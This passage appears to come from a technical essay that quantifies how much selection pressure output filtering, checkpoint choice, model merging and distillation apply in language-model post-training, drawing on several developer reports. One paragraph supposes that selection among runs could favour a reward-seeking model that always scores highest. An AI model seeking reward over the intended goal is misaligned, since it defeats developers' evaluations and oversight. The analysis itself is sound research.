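| *Dockerless* | Learned scorer | Top 25% | 2.00 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| *3DCodeFactory* | Quality scores | Two thresholds, then best of 2 | 0.68 at most | 5,045 | 3,400 at most |
| *Zephyrus-R1*, 4 billion parameters | Correctness and tool use | 31.7%, before the limit per question | 1.66 | 1,801 | 3,000 |
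| *Zephyrus-R1*, 27 billion parameters | Correctness and tool use | 55.0%, before the limit per question | 0.86 | 3,125 | 2,700 |
| *CacheRL*, quality filter | GPT-5 | 44% | 1.18 | 673 | 800 |

Most of these filters apply 0.5 to 3.5 bits of selection per kept output, about as much as best-of-3 to best-of-30. The totals vary far more because the datasets differ in size. The total measures how much evidence the kept outputs give that someone filtered them, so it doubles if a developer applies the same filter to twice as many prompts. It doesn't measure how far the next model's dispositions move. *ZGCM-1* has 130 times the total of *Dockerless*, but its filter changed the probability of a typical example less.

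The totals also combine selection for many different traits. A million bits of selection for correct algebra may contain almost no information about honesty. But the much smaller *CacheRL* dataset clearly changed how a model used tools.

### Choosing between whole models

Developers also choose between checkpoints and between separate training runs. As with outputs, choosing the best of m models exerts at most log₂ m bits of selection. The developer makes this choice once for the whole model, whereas best-of-n filtering selects separately on every prompt.

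However, choosing between models affects everything the chosen model does, including tendencies that no single output reveals. Suppose a developer's training runs produce models that make the doctor a man in 70% of stories on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. A male doctor isn't a flaw in any single story, so a scorer that reads one story at a time has no reason to reject it. But a developer who counts the male doctors in thousands of stories can choose the most balanced of eight models, which would make the doctor a man about 63% of the time.

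This kind of selection can also favour a hidden fault. If one run in ten produces a reward-seeking model, and such models always score highest, choosing the best of eight runs raises the chance of selecting one from 10% to 57%. The effect depends on how much the runs differ. Zhong's 60 self-grading models developed very different personas from the same starting point, but ordinary training against an outside standard probably produces less variety.

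Olmo 3's developers tried several learning rates, compared the resulting models on a set of tests and then asked the best ones a series of informal questions. Such comparisons select partly for luck. When the developers repeated their tests on the same models, scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If 16 equally good models were each tested once on GPQA, the highest score would be about 2.6 points above their average by chance.

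Population-based training trains several models in parallel and repeatedly replaces the worse ones with copies of the better ones. Choosing the best of eight models ten times could exert up to 30 bits of selection. In one experiment from *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), each comparison used 512 tasks with two attempts per task, so the random error in a model's score was up to about 1.6 percentage points. The researchers kept another 512 tasks for the final test so that a lucky score during selection wouldn't inflate the published result.

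Many developers combine models instead of choosing one. Meta averaged Llama 3 models from different experiments, and Olmo 3's developers merged two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) combines the weights of five specialists trained by reinforcement learning. The log₂ m limit doesn't apply to a merged model, because that model wasn't among the candidates and may behave unlike any of them.

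### What the reports leave out

Published reports most often omit the number of rejected outputs. DeepSeek published how many reasoning answers it kept but not how many it sampled, and Meta gave the mix of Llama 3's training examples in percentages instead of counts. According to *K2-Horizon*, open releases disclose their methods for building datasets least often. Its developers published their data, code and 380 checkpoints, so outside researchers can directly measure the shift between checkpoints by sampling outputs from one and calculating their probabilities under another.

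Even a published pass rate may come from too few samples. If a model solves a problem once in four attempts, the estimated shift is 2 bits. But its true success rate might be 1%, which would make the shift 6.6 bits. Small samples therefore underestimate selection on the hardest prompts, where it is strongest.

Developers also shape the outputs before the filter acts, and the filter's bits don't include that effect. Llama 2's developers found that their trained chat model produced the best top-scoring answers at a sampling temperature of 1.2 to 1.3, which makes the choice of words more random than usual. In later rounds for Llama 3, Meta added instructions about tone, style and format. The bits also don't include the effect of revisions. About 20% of Llama 3's programming solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them after seeing the errors.

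The largest gap in measuring selection this way is that many recent models learn from another model's outputs, so the filter's bits measure the shift from that teacher and not from the model in training. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used 1.2 million solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to train one Nemotron model and 477,642 to train another. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If a student and its teacher differ by 0.1 bits per token, they differ by 1,000 bits over a 10,000-token answer, while a filter that keeps a quarter of the teacher's answers adds only 2 bits.

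Some stages transfer behaviour without any filter. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA distilled each of two models from a larger one for a trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing a late stage of reinforcement learning with distillation, in which the student generates the outputs and learns from the probabilities its teachers assign to them. These stages count as zero bits of filtering, but they can pass on the effects of all the selection that shaped the teachers.

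Developers sometimes filter for dispositions. While preparing data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's developers noticed that some teacher models occasionally promoted nationalistic views, and removed outputs containing phrases such as "our values". Olmo 3's developers removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Removing a rare behaviour takes very few bits of selection, but the number of bits doesn't show whether the filter removed the tendency or only its most recognisable phrases. To find out, the developers would have to test the trained model on political questions.
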